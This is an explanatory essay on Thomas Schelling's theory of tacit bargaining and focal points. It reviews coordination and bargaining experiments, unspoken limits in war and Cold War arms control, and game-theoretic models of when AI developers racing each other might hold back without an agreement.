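# Schelling's tacit bargaining, and unspoken restraint in AI races

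## How rivals can agree without talking

In tacit bargaining, parties whose interests partly conflict settle terms when communication between them is incomplete, impossible or not trusted. The term comes from the American economist Thomas Schelling, who set out the idea in a 1957 article, *Bargaining, Communication, and Limited War*, reprinted as chapter 3 of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Schelling wanted to know how enemies come to observe limits in war without an explicit agreement. The same question now arises for AI developers, each of which might slow down if it could count on the others to do so.

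The definition covers three cases. The parties may be unable to negotiate, as armies often are once fighting has started. They may be able to negotiate but unwilling, perhaps because an offer to talk would look like eagerness to settle, or because one side wants the other to keep fearing an unlimited war. Or they may be free to talk, but neither trusts the other to keep a deal. Schelling thought the same logic applied to drivers in a traffic jam and to neighbours who are not on speaking terms.

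### Equilibria and focal points

The argument rests on game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. An equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each party, in which no party can do better by changing only its own. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, explains that equilibria matter because if everybody believed a forecast that was not an equilibrium, at least one party would have reason to act differently, and the forecast would fail. But many games have several equilibria, and this test cannot show which one to expect. One such game is a coordination game, in which each party wants to match what the other does.

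In Myerson's example, two people each choose to be friendly or aggressive. The table shows what one of them ("you") earns, first in Myerson's game and then in a version with one number changed.

| You | The other person | You earn, in Myerson's game | You earn, in the changed game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Friendly | Friendly | 50 | 50 |
| Friendly | Aggressive | 0 | 0 |
| Aggressive | Friendly | 40 | 60 |
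| Aggressive | Aggressive | 20 | 20 |

In Myerson's game, each player does better by being friendly to a friendly player (50 rather than 40) and aggressive to an aggressive one (20 rather than 0). Mutual friendliness and mutual aggression are therefore both equilibria, even though both players would rather have 50 than 20. Raising the reward for exploiting a friendly player from 40 to 60 turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma. Each player then does better by being aggressive whatever the other does, so mutual aggression is the only equilibrium, though both would gain from joint restraint.

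A focal point is an outcome that stands out so clearly that each party expects the other to expect it. It can help parties settle on one of several equilibria, but it cannot create an equilibrium. In the coordination game, a custom or a leader's speech that draws both people's attention to friendliness may be enough, because each wants to be friendly if they expect the other to be. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, the same speech achieves nothing, because a person who fully expects the other to be friendly can earn 60 by exploiting that friendliness. Myerson similarly warns would-be reformers that rational people will depart from a plan that is not an equilibrium. When the same rivals meet repeatedly, restraint can become an equilibrium, and a focal point can then help them settle on it.

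### Schelling's games

Schelling began with people whose interests do not conflict, such as a husband and wife who lose each other in a department store without having agreed where to meet. The husband cannot simply predict where his wife will go, because she will go where she predicts he will go, which depends on where she thinks he expects her to go, and so on without end. They need a place so obvious that each can be sure the other is sure of it, such as the lost-and-found desk, if the store has only one.

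Schelling tried puzzles of this sort on acquaintances and other willing respondents. Asked to name heads or tails and match a partner, 36 people said heads and 6 said tails. Asked where they would go to meet a stranger in New York if no place had been arranged, more than half of a sample from New Haven, Connecticut, picked the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all of them chose noon as the time. A group from elsewhere might well have picked another spot. Schelling thought that imagination mattered at least as much as logic, and that the clue people used to coordinate depended on who they were and what they knew about each other.

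The more important games add a conflict of interest. In one, players A and B each choose heads or tails without communicating. A match on heads pays $3 to A and $2 to B, a match on tails pays $2 to A and $3 to B, and a mismatch pays nothing. If everyone had held out for the $3, nobody would have won anything. But 16 of 22 people in A's position chose heads, and so did 15 of 22 in B's position, even though a match on heads paid them less. Giving way was the better choice for B, because against those A's heads paid an average of $1.45 and tails only 82 cents.

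If the players are paired at random, both choose heads in 49.6% of pairs (16/22 × 15/22) and both choose tails in 8.7% (6/22 × 7/22), so they match about 58% of the time. A averages about $1.66 and B about $1.25. Two people tossing coins would match half the time and average $1.25 each, so nearly all the gain from the habit of putting heads first goes to A.

Players coordinated more often when they had a stronger convention to follow. Three players, called A, B and C, each wrote those letters in some order and won prizes only if all three lists matched. The player whose letter came first won $3, the next $2 and the last $1. Alphabetical order was the choice of 9 of 12 A's, 10 of 12 B's and 14 of 16 C's, so the players who gained least from it were the most likely to choose it. A random trio would have agreed on it about 55% of the time, whereas three players choosing orders at random would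 match only once in 36 tries.

Schelling also asked people to play two commanders, each of whom wants as much of a map as possible but wants even more to avoid a clash. Each draws the line that the troops will occupy, and they clash if the lines overlap or leave a sizeable gap. On one side 14 of 22 commanders drew their line exactly along the river, and on the other 14 of 21 did. (The 21 is inferred from Schelling's count of those who avoided the river.) The other 15 commanders drew 14 different lines, and only one of the 56 possible pairings among them would have avoided a clash. The map had only one river but so many roads that no road stood out. When both commanders chose the river, whoever happened to start on the side with the better land kept it.

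Information can destroy a focal point as well as create one. In another game, two people with incomes of $100 and $150 had to cover a joint tax bill of $25 by each writing down a share. If the shares added up to less than $25, each paid the full $25. Most players divided the bill in proportion to income, $10 and $15 (7 of the 10 poorer players and 5 of the 6 richer ones). When Schelling added details such as family size and spending habits, most players on both sides chose an equal split, because the incomes no longer stood out among the other details.

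None of these results is especially fair, and Schelling did not claim they were. A party can even gain from being unreachable. In a variant where two parachutists must find each other, only one knew where the other had landed. Nearly all the informed players accepted that they would have to walk to their partner, while most of the uninformed players stayed put.

Schelling expected the same pull to operate when people can talk. In most negotiations, both sides would prefer any of a range of deals to no deal, and each knows this about the other. So at almost any point in the range, either side might still back down, and the talks can end only at a point where neither expects the other to retreat further. A conspicuous point creates that expectation, and Schelling made the case for stopping at one by asking, "If not here, where?" A negotiator who has demanded 60% and comes down to 50% can plausibly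 stop there, whereas one who comes down to 49% looks likely to keep conceding.

### What later experiments found

Schelling called his sample unscientific and offered the results as illustrations. He had a few dozen questionnaires per game, and in some cases fewer than ten. Many later experiments have used real money to repeat the games in which players' interests don't conflict, and people do coordinate well in them. For bargaining, the harder question is whether people still follow a cue that puts them at a disadvantage.

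Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, tested this with games like Schelling's unequal heads-or-tails. Two players each picked X or Y and earned money only if their choices matched. When a match on either option paid both players $5, 76% chose X, enough for two random players to match 64% of the time. The experimenters then made one option pay more to one player and the other option pay more to the other. Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020) report the results in *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games*, a review of the field. The matching rate fell to 38%, worse than tossing coins, when the favoured player got $5.10 and the other got $5. It was 46% with $6 against $5 and 47% with $10 against $5.

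Greed explains only part of this. At a difference of ten cents, the players whom X favoured chose X less often than the players it disfavoured. Both sides tended to give way, so they failed to coordinate. At the larger differences, they failed because most players on both sides chose their own bigger prize. The problem was not just that the sums were too small, because the label still did not help in the games with a conflict when Parravano and Poulsen (2015) tripled all the payoffs. Schelling had expected people to accept the smaller share as long as the conflict was small next to the gain from agreeing. Ten cents is surely small next to five dollars, so he was wrong about this kind of game.

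*Focal points in tacit bargaining problems* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2013) reports a better result from a game that looks more like bargaining. Each player has a base on one side of a nine-by-nine grid, and discs worth money lie on the squares. Both players privately mark the discs they claim. If they claim any of the same discs, both get nothing; otherwise, each keeps what he or she claimed. With two discs of different value, the players face the same conflict as in the X-and-Y game. In some layouts one disc lies near each base, which suggests an obvious division, and in the control layouts both discs lie midway between the bases. The table shows how much of the money a random pair of players could expect to take home.

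| Values of the two discs | One disc near each base | Both discs midway |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal | 84.4% | 46.7% |
| £6 and £5 | 64.8% | 48.6% |
| £8 and £3 | 51.4% | 45.7% |
| £10 and £1 | 36.9% | 35.0% |

Nearness clearly helped when the discs were worth £6 and £5, and more than three-quarters of the players on each side claimed the disc closer to them, whether it was worth more or less than the other. The benefit shrank as the values moved apart, and at £10 and £1 it was too small to distinguish from chance. Agreement over two discs nearly always pays out both, so these percentages are roughly rates of agreement. They can be roughly compared with the X-and-Y game at the same six-to-five ratio, where players matched 46% of the time.

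*Novel evidence of team reasoning in spatially-framed experimental bargaining games* (2025), by the group behind the bargaining table, offers some likely reasons why the cue survived on the table but failed in the X-and-Y game. In the X-and-Y game, players look at a list of who gets how much, which makes the inequality obvious, and the letter is an arbitrary tag on an option they already understand. On the table, players think about what to claim for themselves, and a disc close to their own base feels a little like their property. These explanations are plausible rather than proven, because the two games differ in several ways at once.

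An older experiment supports the idea that a cue works better when it points to a person. Cooper and colleagues (1993), as summarised in a review by Isoni and colleagues, ran a game in which agreement gave one player 600 points and the other 200. When the players chose simultaneously, they reached the outcome that favoured the "row" player 19% of the time. This rose to 62% when the row player moved first, even though the other player couldn't see the move, and to 96% when the row player could send a non-binding message. Schelling had predicted something close to this last result, arguing that a parachutist whose radio can transmit but not receive is in the strongest position.

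Later work found that rivalry over which agreement to reach harms coordination more than unequal payoffs do. In a "pizza night" game, both ways of agreeing favour the same player, so the payoffs are unequal but the players have nothing to fight over. People agreed more often in this game, even with payoffs as lopsided as 17 to 4, than in games where each player preferred a different outcome. Real rivals seldom know each other's payoffs exactly. *Focal Points and Payoff Information in Tacit Bargaining* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2017) found no support for the hope that this uncertainty would blur the conflict and let the cue work. Players who knew only their own payoffs coordinated no better than players who knew everything, and if anything slightly worse. They could not ignore what they knew about their own interests, even though it did not help them reach agreement.

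Two theories compete to explain how people think in these games. According to level-k theory, a player imagines a naive opponent, or one who is reasoning about a naive opponent, and picks the best reply. Such a player considers payoffs first and uses labels only to break ties, which would explain why ten cents was enough to make the X useless. According to team reasoning, a player asks what rule would be best for both of them to follow. Neither theory fits all the evidence. Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2017) offered players three options paying the pair (10, 9), (9, 10) or (9, 8), and only 5.6% took the third, even though it stood out. When the third option paid (9, 9), 69% took it. Level-k theory implies that hardly anyone should choose the third option in either game, while team reasoning implies that players should favour it in both.

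The 2025 bargaining-table experiment is the closest of these to a test of restraint. The researchers changed one rule, so that a disc claimed by both players was lost but they kept their other discs. Under this rule a player never loses by claiming everything, but if both players do it, both get nothing. This is slightly milder than a prisoner's dilemma, because claiming a disc the other player has also claimed destroys it and brings no profit. Across 24 games with 100 participants, between 35% and 63% claimed every disc. Most of the rest asked for about half the value, and players claimed discs on their own side more often than discs on the far side. Pairs could expect to take home 43% of the money in layouts with a spatial cue, against 40% without one. Many people held back even though claiming everything carried no risk, but enough claimed everything that the cue made little difference.

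Even without conflict, a focal point can fail because too much else is prominent. Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2024), in *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points*, paid students $5 if they chose the same item as a partner from a list of three. When the list was two obscure American presidents and the Chinese city of Tianjin, 64% chose Tianjin, the odd one out. When the presidents were Lincoln and Washington, only 22% chose Tianjin, and the rest were divided between the two presidents. Yet 80% of another group picked Tianjin from that same list when asked to find the item that differed. People could see the solution but did not use it to coordinate, much as in Schelling's tax game with the extra details.

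Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2014), in *Efficiency, Equality, and Labeling*, studied bargaining with communication by letting players revise their claims to discs on the bargaining table for 90 seconds, in full view of each other. The players mostly avoided wasting any money, and then kept the shares as equal as they could. The position of the discs influenced who got the larger share only when several divisions were equally good on both counts. So Schelling was right that such details still have some influence when people can talk, but in this experiment the influence was weak.

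In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) ran the same games on more than 20 language models. The models often coordinated as well as people or better, but did worse where the obvious answer depended on local culture. Longer reasoning did not help. In a bargaining-table game against recorded human choices, the open-weight model GPT-oss-120B did about as well as a simple program that assigns each disc to the nearest player.

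## Limits in war and arms control without a treaty

A war stays limited only if both sides observe some limits, but enemies are often unable or unwilling to negotiate them. In the 1950s the United States was more likely to answer a local attack with atomic weapons if it expected the exchange to stay limited. Schelling pointed out that the Soviet Union could therefore make an atomic response less likely by refusing to discuss limits at all. Enemies who will not discuss limits can only settle on ones that each side can recognise on its own.

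Schelling concluded that the terms have to be qualitative limits, which differ from their alternatives in kind and not only in amount. He also concluded that the parties may have to accept terms that are unfair to one of them, or a nuisance to both, if their expectations cannot converge on any others.

### Why "no gas" is easier to keep than "some gas"

Schelling's first example was poison gas, which Germany and the Western Allies never used against each other on the battlefield in the Second World War. Other rules were conceivable, some perhaps fairer, such as gas only against soldiers, gas only for the defending side, or no gas without warning. But "no gas" avoided the questions these rules raised about how much, where and when, which two enemies guessing separately were unlikely to answer the same way. The enemies also had reason to choose the rule they were most likely to agree on at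 the first attempt, because a failure might have ruined the chance of any rule. They also had a precedent in the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of gas in war.

In the Korean War of 1950 to 1953, the limits followed geography. Water surrounds the peninsula, and a river marks most of its northern border. The 38th parallel, which had divided North from South before the war, was one obvious place to stop. Another was the "waist", where the peninsula narrows. An army could advance to the waist without seeming determined to go further, or fall back to it without seeming about to collapse. American aid to the French in Indochina followed a similarly clear distinction, between sending material and sending people. Sending a few soldiers would have given no clue about how many more might follow.

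The United States also used no atomic weapons in Korea. In Appendix A of *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling argued that the line between atomic and other weapons existed because each side expected the other to treat atomic weapons as different, and that tradition strengthened this expectation. In his view, the line did not depend on the weapons' physical effects, since a small atomic weapon might do no more damage than conventional explosives. A limit on the size of atomic bombs would have to be set at some number, and no number except zero stands out from those near it.

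Such a limit can hold without anyone to enforce it, because a government that breaks it cannot count on finding another limit before the war widens. It may prefer losing a limited war to risking a wider one. Fear of escalation makes mutual restraint an equilibrium, and a conspicuous line achieves nothing without that fear.

One side can sometimes create a limit just by proposing it. Suppose two people are in a plane, and one remarks that if they ever had to find each other on the ground, he would head for the highest hill. If they later have to jump, the other will go to the hill, even if she had been about to object. Schelling inferred that a government can propose a limit to an enemy who refuses to reply. Even a rejection may not matter, as long as the enemy has clearly heard the proposal and makes no rival one. Cooper and colleagues' experiment with non-binding messages supports this,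 at least where both sides strongly want to coordinate.

The obvious objection is that almost any place where a war stopped can look conspicuous in hindsight. In Korea, each side crossed the 38th parallel at some point, and the 1953 armistice line followed the front, not the parallel. If the front had settled at the peninsula's narrow waist, that would have looked like the natural choice. Schelling conceded part of this in advance. He claimed to show where to look for terms, not how likely the parties were to agree on them, and he thought that Korea and the non-use of gas were better evidence for limited war than his whole analysis. The theory can still be tested, because a lasting unspoken limit on quantity, such as a ration of gas shells, would count against it.

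The political scientist Jeffrey Legro explained the gas case differently in *Cooperation under Fire* (1995). He compared gas with submarine attacks on merchant ships and the bombing of civilians, which governments had also tried to restrict before the war. Between Britain and Germany, only the limit on gas held. Legro attributed the difference to military culture, meaning each service's beliefs about how to fight. Submarine warfare suited the German navy and bombing suited the Royal Air Force, but no service in either country favored gas.

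This is a serious objection to any claim that a clear rule is enough. The rule that submarines had to see a merchant crew to safety before sinking the ship was also fairly clear. But culture does not explain everything. Japan used gas against Chinese forces, which could not reply in kind, so fear of retaliation probably mattered in Europe. Taking the two accounts together, I think military culture kept the temptation to use gas small, and a simple rule backed by fear of retaliation was then enough.

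### From limited war to arms control

In 1960 Schelling applied the argument to peacetime in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, an article in *Daedalus*, which reprinted it in 2005. He suggested that one side could hold back without a treaty, and continue only while the other did something comparable. Governments usually thought of arms control as a detailed treaty, but he thought the superpowers already practised a good deal of this reciprocal restraint. Their patrolling bombers kept to certain lines, and neither side jammed the other's military communications.

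None of this required trust. Carter's *Emerging Themes in Nuclear Arms Control* describes the condition that the contributors to *Daedalus* had in mind, in which each side has given up hope of gaining an advantage through all-out competition but still fears that the other might gain one. But informal restraint demands more clarity than a treaty. The parties to a treaty can point to its text even if they misunderstand each other's motives. Without a text, each side has to show by its conduct what it is doing and what it expects in return. The United States might spend more on missiles that could survive a surprise attack in order to make a hasty war less likely, but the Soviet Union might notice only the larger budget.

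Schelling's article also leaves a difficulty unresolved. Whether a weapon makes war more likely often depends on fine details. A reconnaissance satellite, for example, can warn a defender or find targets for an attacker. But rivals who do not negotiate can keep only crude limits, and those are not always the limits that would make them safer.

Schelling developed the approach with Morton Halperin in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). The book treats arms control and deterrence as tools for the same security goals, according to *Recalibrating Arms Control for Emerging Technologies* (Péczeli, 2024). *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* (Gavin, 2026) reports that copies reached many members of the Kennedy administration within weeks of the inauguration. Although the book argued for restraint without treaties, its ideas later laid the groundwork for the superpower arms treaties of the 1970s.

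Schelling cared most about restraint in the use of nuclear weapons. In 1960 he expected both superpowers to refrain from using them in a limited war, even though both officially dismissed the idea, and he doubted that a written document would make the restraint much stronger. It had lasted six decades when he gave his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, in December 2005. In it he recalled that Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wanted to remove the taboo on these weapons in 1953, but that President Lyndon Johnson denied in 1964 that any nuclear weapon could be called conventional. Israel did not use nuclear weapons in the 1973 war, nor did the Soviet Union in Afghanistan. Neither was fighting a nuclear-armed enemy, so fear of direct nuclear retaliation does not fully explain the restraint. Schelling thought the tradition had become an asset worth protecting. But this is only one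 case, and luck may have played a large part in it.

### The test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The main example in Schelling's article was a halt in nuclear testing that was still in force when he wrote. An American test in the Pacific in 1954 had spread radioactive fallout over a wide area, and public protests grew in the following years. *Arms Control without Treaties* (Bunn and Holloway, 1998) describes how the halt came about. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev halted his country's tests first, in March 1958, but reserved the right to resume if the other nuclear powers kept testing. They did so that summer, and Soviet tests resumed in the autumn. President Dwight Eisenhower began an American moratorium at the start of November, on condition that the Soviet Union did not test. After two last Soviet tests in the first days of that month, both sides stopped.

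No document set out the terms of the moratorium, and neither side could inspect the other. Atmospheric tests were hard to hide, but small underground tests were not, especially once scientists realised that a large cavern could muffle an explosion. Schelling thought the Soviet Union had probably kept to the moratorium, except perhaps for the tests that were easiest to disguise. He also thought a complete halt was more likely to last than a selective one. If each side had chosen which bomb sizes and test sites to permit, the two would have been unlikely to choose the same ones or to accept each other's choices as equivalent.

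The halt lasted almost three years. France, which was outside the arrangement, began testing in 1960, and the Soviet Union used the French tests as an excuse when it resumed in 1961, after sharp disputes with the United States over Berlin. President John F. Kennedy soon resumed as well. Negotiations for a permanent ban, which the moratorium was supposed to help, had meanwhile stalled over inspections. Schelling was right that each side would resume if the other did, but that prospect did not deter the Soviet Union once it wanted to test.

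In June 1963 Kennedy made a narrower offer: the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as the Soviet Union did not. Soviet testing paused, and that summer the two countries and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which allowed only underground tests. The new limit was still qualitative, and it roughly separated tests that were easy to detect from those that were not.

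A later moratorium has lasted much longer. The five main nuclear powers held their last full-scale tests in 1990 (Russia), 1991 (Britain), 1992 (the United States) and 1996 (France and China), according to *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns* (Bugos and Masterson, 2021). Congress passed a law ending American tests after September 1996 unless another country tested after that date. All five powers have signed a comprehensive test ban, but it has not come into force.

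### The initiatives of 1991

On 27 September 1991, a month after a failed coup in Moscow, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would bring home most of its non-strategic nuclear weapons, such as artillery shells and short-range missile warheads, and remove others from surface ships. It would dismantle more than 3,000 warheads and store over 1,000 more. Bush was worried that Moscow might lose control of similar Soviet weapons scattered across its republics. He suggested that Mikhail Gorbachev respond in kind but did not require it. The United States could have reversed the first withdrawals if Gorbachev had not responded satisfactorily.

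Gorbachev answered eight days later and went further, with pledges that Bunn and Holloway say covered more than 10,000 weapons. Both sides also took their strategic bombers and some long-range missiles off alert. Who moved first is less clear. The National Security Archive (2016), which published declassified documents on the episode, notes that Bush was taking up proposals Gorbachev had made years earlier. Soviet withdrawals from the outlying republics had also begun before Bush spoke.

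Neither side could see much of what the other did with its warheads. In *Soviet Tactical Nuclear Forces and Gorbachev's Nuclear Pledges* (1991), the CIA estimated that carrying out the pledges would destroy almost 75% of the Soviet stock of tactical warheads, but doubted that Gorbachev could do it. The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, and Boris Yeltsin renewed the pledges for Russia the next month. NTI, a nonprofit organisation that works on nuclear risks, estimates that perhaps 17,000 weapons in total were withdrawn from service, the deepest cut in nuclear arsenals to date. No treaty ever covered these weapons. In June 2023 Vladimir Putin said that the first Russian tactical warheads had arrived in Belarus, one of the former Soviet republics that had given up such weapons.

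These initiatives were hardly tacit, because both leaders announced their terms in public. Bunn and Holloway also find it hard to believe that the two leaders had not consulted beforehand. Each government had its own reasons for giving up the weapons, so neither had much temptation to cheat. The table shows the outcomes of some other Cold War cases that Bunn and Holloway reviewed.

| Restraint | First move | Response | Outcome |
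| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soviet troop cuts, 1953–61 | Soviet Union, without conditions | The United States dismissed them as propaganda | Khrushchev abandoned the latest cuts in 1961 |
| Missiles in Cuba and Turkey, 1962 | Secret, unwritten deal | Each side withdrew its missiles | Both withdrawals went ahead |
| No attacks on reconnaissance satellites | The United States held back and made this known | The Soviet Union held back too | Treaties in 1967 and 1972 |
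| No tests of anti-satellite weapons | Soviet Union, from 1983 | A US test in 1985, then a halt by Congress in 1986 | Congressional limits lasted until 1995 |
| Soviet troop cuts, 1988 | Soviet Union, without conditions | NATO made concessions from 1989 | Treaty in 1990 |

Most of the successes were conditional, meaning that one side offered a specific step and required a specific step in return. Bunn and Holloway believe that secret talks came before all the successful conditional measures that followed the Cuban missile crisis in the 1960s. The boldest unconditional move, Gorbachev's troop cuts of 1988, had the largest effects, but critics at home attacked him fiercely for getting too little back. These cases are better evidence that states can show restraint without a treaty than that they can do so without talking.

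### When the other side misreads the signal

Rivals who rely on conduct and hints can misunderstand each other badly. In early October 1950, as American troops approached the 38th parallel in Korea, the Chinese premier Zhou Enlai told the Indian ambassador in Beijing that China would enter the war if they crossed it. American officials did not believe the warning, partly because they distrusted the ambassador. Their troops crossed within days, and Chinese forces entered Korea later that month. The Americans knew which line Zhou meant, but a conspicuous line could not show them whether China would fight over it. Other limits held after China entered the war. For instance, American aircraft did not bomb Chinese territory across the border, and China did not attack American bases in Japan.

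The bombing of North Vietnam from 1965 is more awkward for Schelling. As Gavin describes it, the Johnson administration hoped that measured, gradually increasing attacks would persuade the North to stop supporting the insurgency in the South. Schelling's link to the campaign was his friend and protégé John McNaughton, an assistant secretary of defense. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan, in *All Pain, No Gain* (2005), McNaughton asked Schelling what kind of bombing would send the right signal. After more than an hour, neither man could say what the North should be made to do, or how the United States would know that it had complied. Schelling advised that any campaign should last no more than three weeks, because it would have worked by then or would never work. The bombing went on for more than three years. Schelling supplied much of the theory and some private advice, but nothing in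 Kaplan's account shows that he designed the campaign.

Schelling's defenders can reply that the gradual bombing was coercion, not tacit bargaining. In *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control* (1987), the political scientists George Downs and David Rocke reserve the term for attempts to reach an outcome that requires some joint, voluntary behaviour. The bombing was also a matter of degree, so by Schelling's own argument it was a poor way to show where the violence would stop. I find this reply only partly convincing, because Schelling did not always follow that argument. In a memo that Kennedy read during the Berlin crisis of July 1961, Schelling proposed that nuclear weapons, if used, should mainly send messages about risk rather than destroy targets. Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official, later objected that if one side used three weapons, the other might use six, and the first would then use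 twelve. Appendix A had already explained why such a sequence has no natural stopping place.

### When each side sees the other imperfectly

Even when both sides understand the limit, each may be unable to tell whether the other is keeping it. Downs and Rocke modeled this problem, with each state adjusting its arms to what it can observe of its rival's. Because the observations contain errors, a state may punish a rival that has done nothing wrong, or miss one that has cheated.

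Tacit restraint is harder to sustain when signs of cheating are unreliable. In the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section, each side gets 50 for joint restraint, 20 for joint aggression and 60 for exploiting a restrained rival. Assume the game is repeated and both sides hold back until they see signs of cheating, then never hold back again. If the signs are always accurate, restraint is worthwhile as long as the chance of another round is at least 25%. If the signs appear in 50% of rounds when somebody cheats and 10% of rounds when nobody does, that chance must be at least 48%. Even if neither side cheats, a false sign will end restraint after ten rounds on average if play continues that long. If the figures are 40% and 30%, restraint is not worthwhile even with a 99% chance of another round.

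The players could ignore weak evidence of cheating, which would prevent some needless breakdowns but let a player cheat more before the others respond. Uncertainty also makes restraint harder to begin. Bunn and Holloway cite Downs and Rocke's 1990 book for the finding that states are less likely to make the first move when they are unsure how a rival will respond, especially if officials want quick results. Private talks beforehand can reduce that uncertainty, which may be why they preceded so many of the successful cases.

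Schelling had made a related point about arms races in 1960. Suppose each side feels safe as long as its rival has less than twice as many missiles. Both can stop at a modest level if they know the true numbers, but otherwise each may keep building for fear of falling too far behind.

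## When restraint in an AI race could hold without an agreement

Restraint in an AI race could hold without an agreement if joint restraint were an equilibrium, both sides recognised the same limit, and each could tell soon enough to respond whether the other was keeping to it.

### When holding back is stable

Whether joint restraint is an equilibrium depends largely on how dangerous it is to race. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, built a game in which two players run rival technology companies. In each round, a player chooses safe development, which moves the company forward one step, or unsafe development, which moves it one and a half steps and earns more in that round. The race has a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The company that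 is ahead at the end wins 100 points, or the two share them if they tie. But a company that wins or ties may suffer a setback and lose everything it has earned. The risk of a setback rises with how often the company chose unsafe development, and reaches its maximum if the company never chose safe development.

The table shows average earnings for companies that make the same choice in every round, at three levels of maximum risk.

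| You | The other company | You earn, at 30% risk | At 60% risk | At 95% risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe | Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe | Safe | 85.1 | 48.6 | 6.1 |
| Safe | Unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 47.6 | 27.2 | 3.4 |

Two safe companies earn 59 points each, which is half the prize plus one point for each of nine rounds. An unsafe company earns 121.6 against a safe one, or 68 against another unsafe one, multiplied by its chance of avoiding a setback. At a 30% risk of a setback, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, because unsafe development earns more whatever the other company does. At 60%, each company does best by matching the other, so joint safety and joint racing are both equilibria. At 95%, safe development earns more whatever the other company does. A focal point can decide the outcome only in the middle case, when the risk is between about 51.5%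 and 92.1%. Below about 13%, two unsafe companies earn more than two safe ones, so they have no reason to want restraint.

The middle range is less promising once companies can respond to each other. Suppose one company develops unsafely in the first round and then copies its rival's last move. Against a rival that is always safe, it finishes half a step ahead and takes the whole prize at little risk. When Fernández Domingos and Han added such strategies, unconditional safety was not an equilibrium at any of the risk levels they tested (10%, 60% and 90%). At 60% only racing was stable, while at 90% the stable strategy was to start safe and then copy the rival.

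The risk in this game is also private. A setback hurts only the company that suffers it, and a company that loses the race cannot have one. An AI catastrophe might harm the loser too. Suppose instead that a setback wiped out both companies' earnings, and was equally likely whether one or both of them raced. With companies that make the same choice throughout, joint safety would still become stable at a risk of 51.5%. But a company facing an unsafe rival would always do better by racing too, because it would earn 68 instead of 5.4 if there was no setback, and nothing either way if there was one. Joint racing would therefore stay stable at any risk short of certainty, even though the shared danger gives the companies a reason to stop together.

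The experiment had 338 participants, who played online for small sums. After the first round, they chose unsafe development 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% when it was 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted more safe choices at 90% than at 60%, but found no difference. A player's taste for gambling didn't predict unsafe choices either. The rival's last move was the clearest predictor, with the odds of an unsafe choice about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just made one.

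Some of this link may only mean that certain pairs raced more than others. An analysis that allowed for those differences found a weaker link, which narrowly missed statistical significance. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker still. Players who had fallen behind were more likely to race, but mainly when both players had been safe in the previous round, and the researchers found this pattern while exploring the data, not in a planned test.

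### When each doubts that the other will stop

*Racing to Ruin*, a working paper by the economists Fudenberg and Koh dated 17 August 2026, models two firms that keep advancing a technology until they choose to stop. A disaster would strike both firms. The danger comes from pushing the frontier forward, so it ends only when both have stopped. Once the danger is high enough compared with the profit from going further, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other does. The heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic described much the same preference in January 2026.

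Two firms will stop racing without an agreement if each sees at once when the other stops and knows that the other is rational. The technology eventually reaches a level at which a firm would stop even if its rival stood still. Either firm can then stop, knowing that the other will notice and follow, so in every equilibrium both have stopped by that point. If there is a delay in noticing, the firm that stops first loses ground to a rival that is still racing, while the danger continues. If the delay is long enough, racing until disaster is also an equilibrium.

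Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that its rival is irrational and will never stop. The result depends on how likely each firm thinks its rival is to be rational. The percentages below follow from one of the paper's numerical examples, in which racing leads to disaster after an average of one unit of time and firms take an average of two units to notice that a rival has stopped.

- **Low trust (below about 9%).** No firm ever stops, and disaster is certain.
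- **Medium trust (about 9% to 17%).** Two rational firms may both stop immediately or both race forever. Neither will stop first, but each will stop at an agreed or obvious moment if it expects the other to do so.
- **High trust (above about 17%).** Stopping first can now be worthwhile. Two rational firms might still race forever, but the chance of this shrinks as trust grows. If each thinks the other is as likely to be rational as not, it is at most about 4%.

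The percentages are so low because the example assumes an extremely dangerous race, and they are not estimates for real companies. Tacit bargaining could help most in the medium zone, because the firms there need a moment at which each expects the other to stop. The paper does not explain how they would find that moment. Neither the paper nor the race experiment cites Schelling, although both models fit his argument that a focal point can lead players to an existing equilibrium but cannot create one.

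Faster monitoring can either help or hurt restraint. It lets a rival respond sooner to a firm that stops first, but it also makes racing on until the other firm has visibly stopped less risky. Suppose, in the same example, that each firm gives the other about an 8% chance of being rational. If news that a firm has stopped takes more than about 2.3 units of time on average to reach its rival, stopping together is an equilibrium. If it takes between about 0.6 and 2.3 units, stopping together is not an equilibrium, and both firms race until disaster. Below about 0.6 units, stopping first becomes worthwhile, so one firm can stop and a rational rival will follow once it notices.

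In this model, a firm that stops can never restart. A developer that pauses conditionally, however, can resume if its rivals do not follow. That makes pausing less risky, but it also gives rivals less reason to believe that the pause will last. Fudenberg and Koh leave this case to future work.

### Which limits rivals could both recognise

Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, apply Schelling's idea of a focal point to military AI. They cite *The Strategy of Conflict* to argue that rivals keep clear limits such as "no gas" more easily than complicated ones. They review past attempts at arms control and conclude that complete bans have usually lasted better in war than rules allowing a weapon in some circumstances. They also think that states have occasionally restrained themselves without a formal agreement, and give anti-satellite weapons and neutron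 bombs as examples. However, the United States and the Soviet Union had both tested anti-satellite weapons before they held back.

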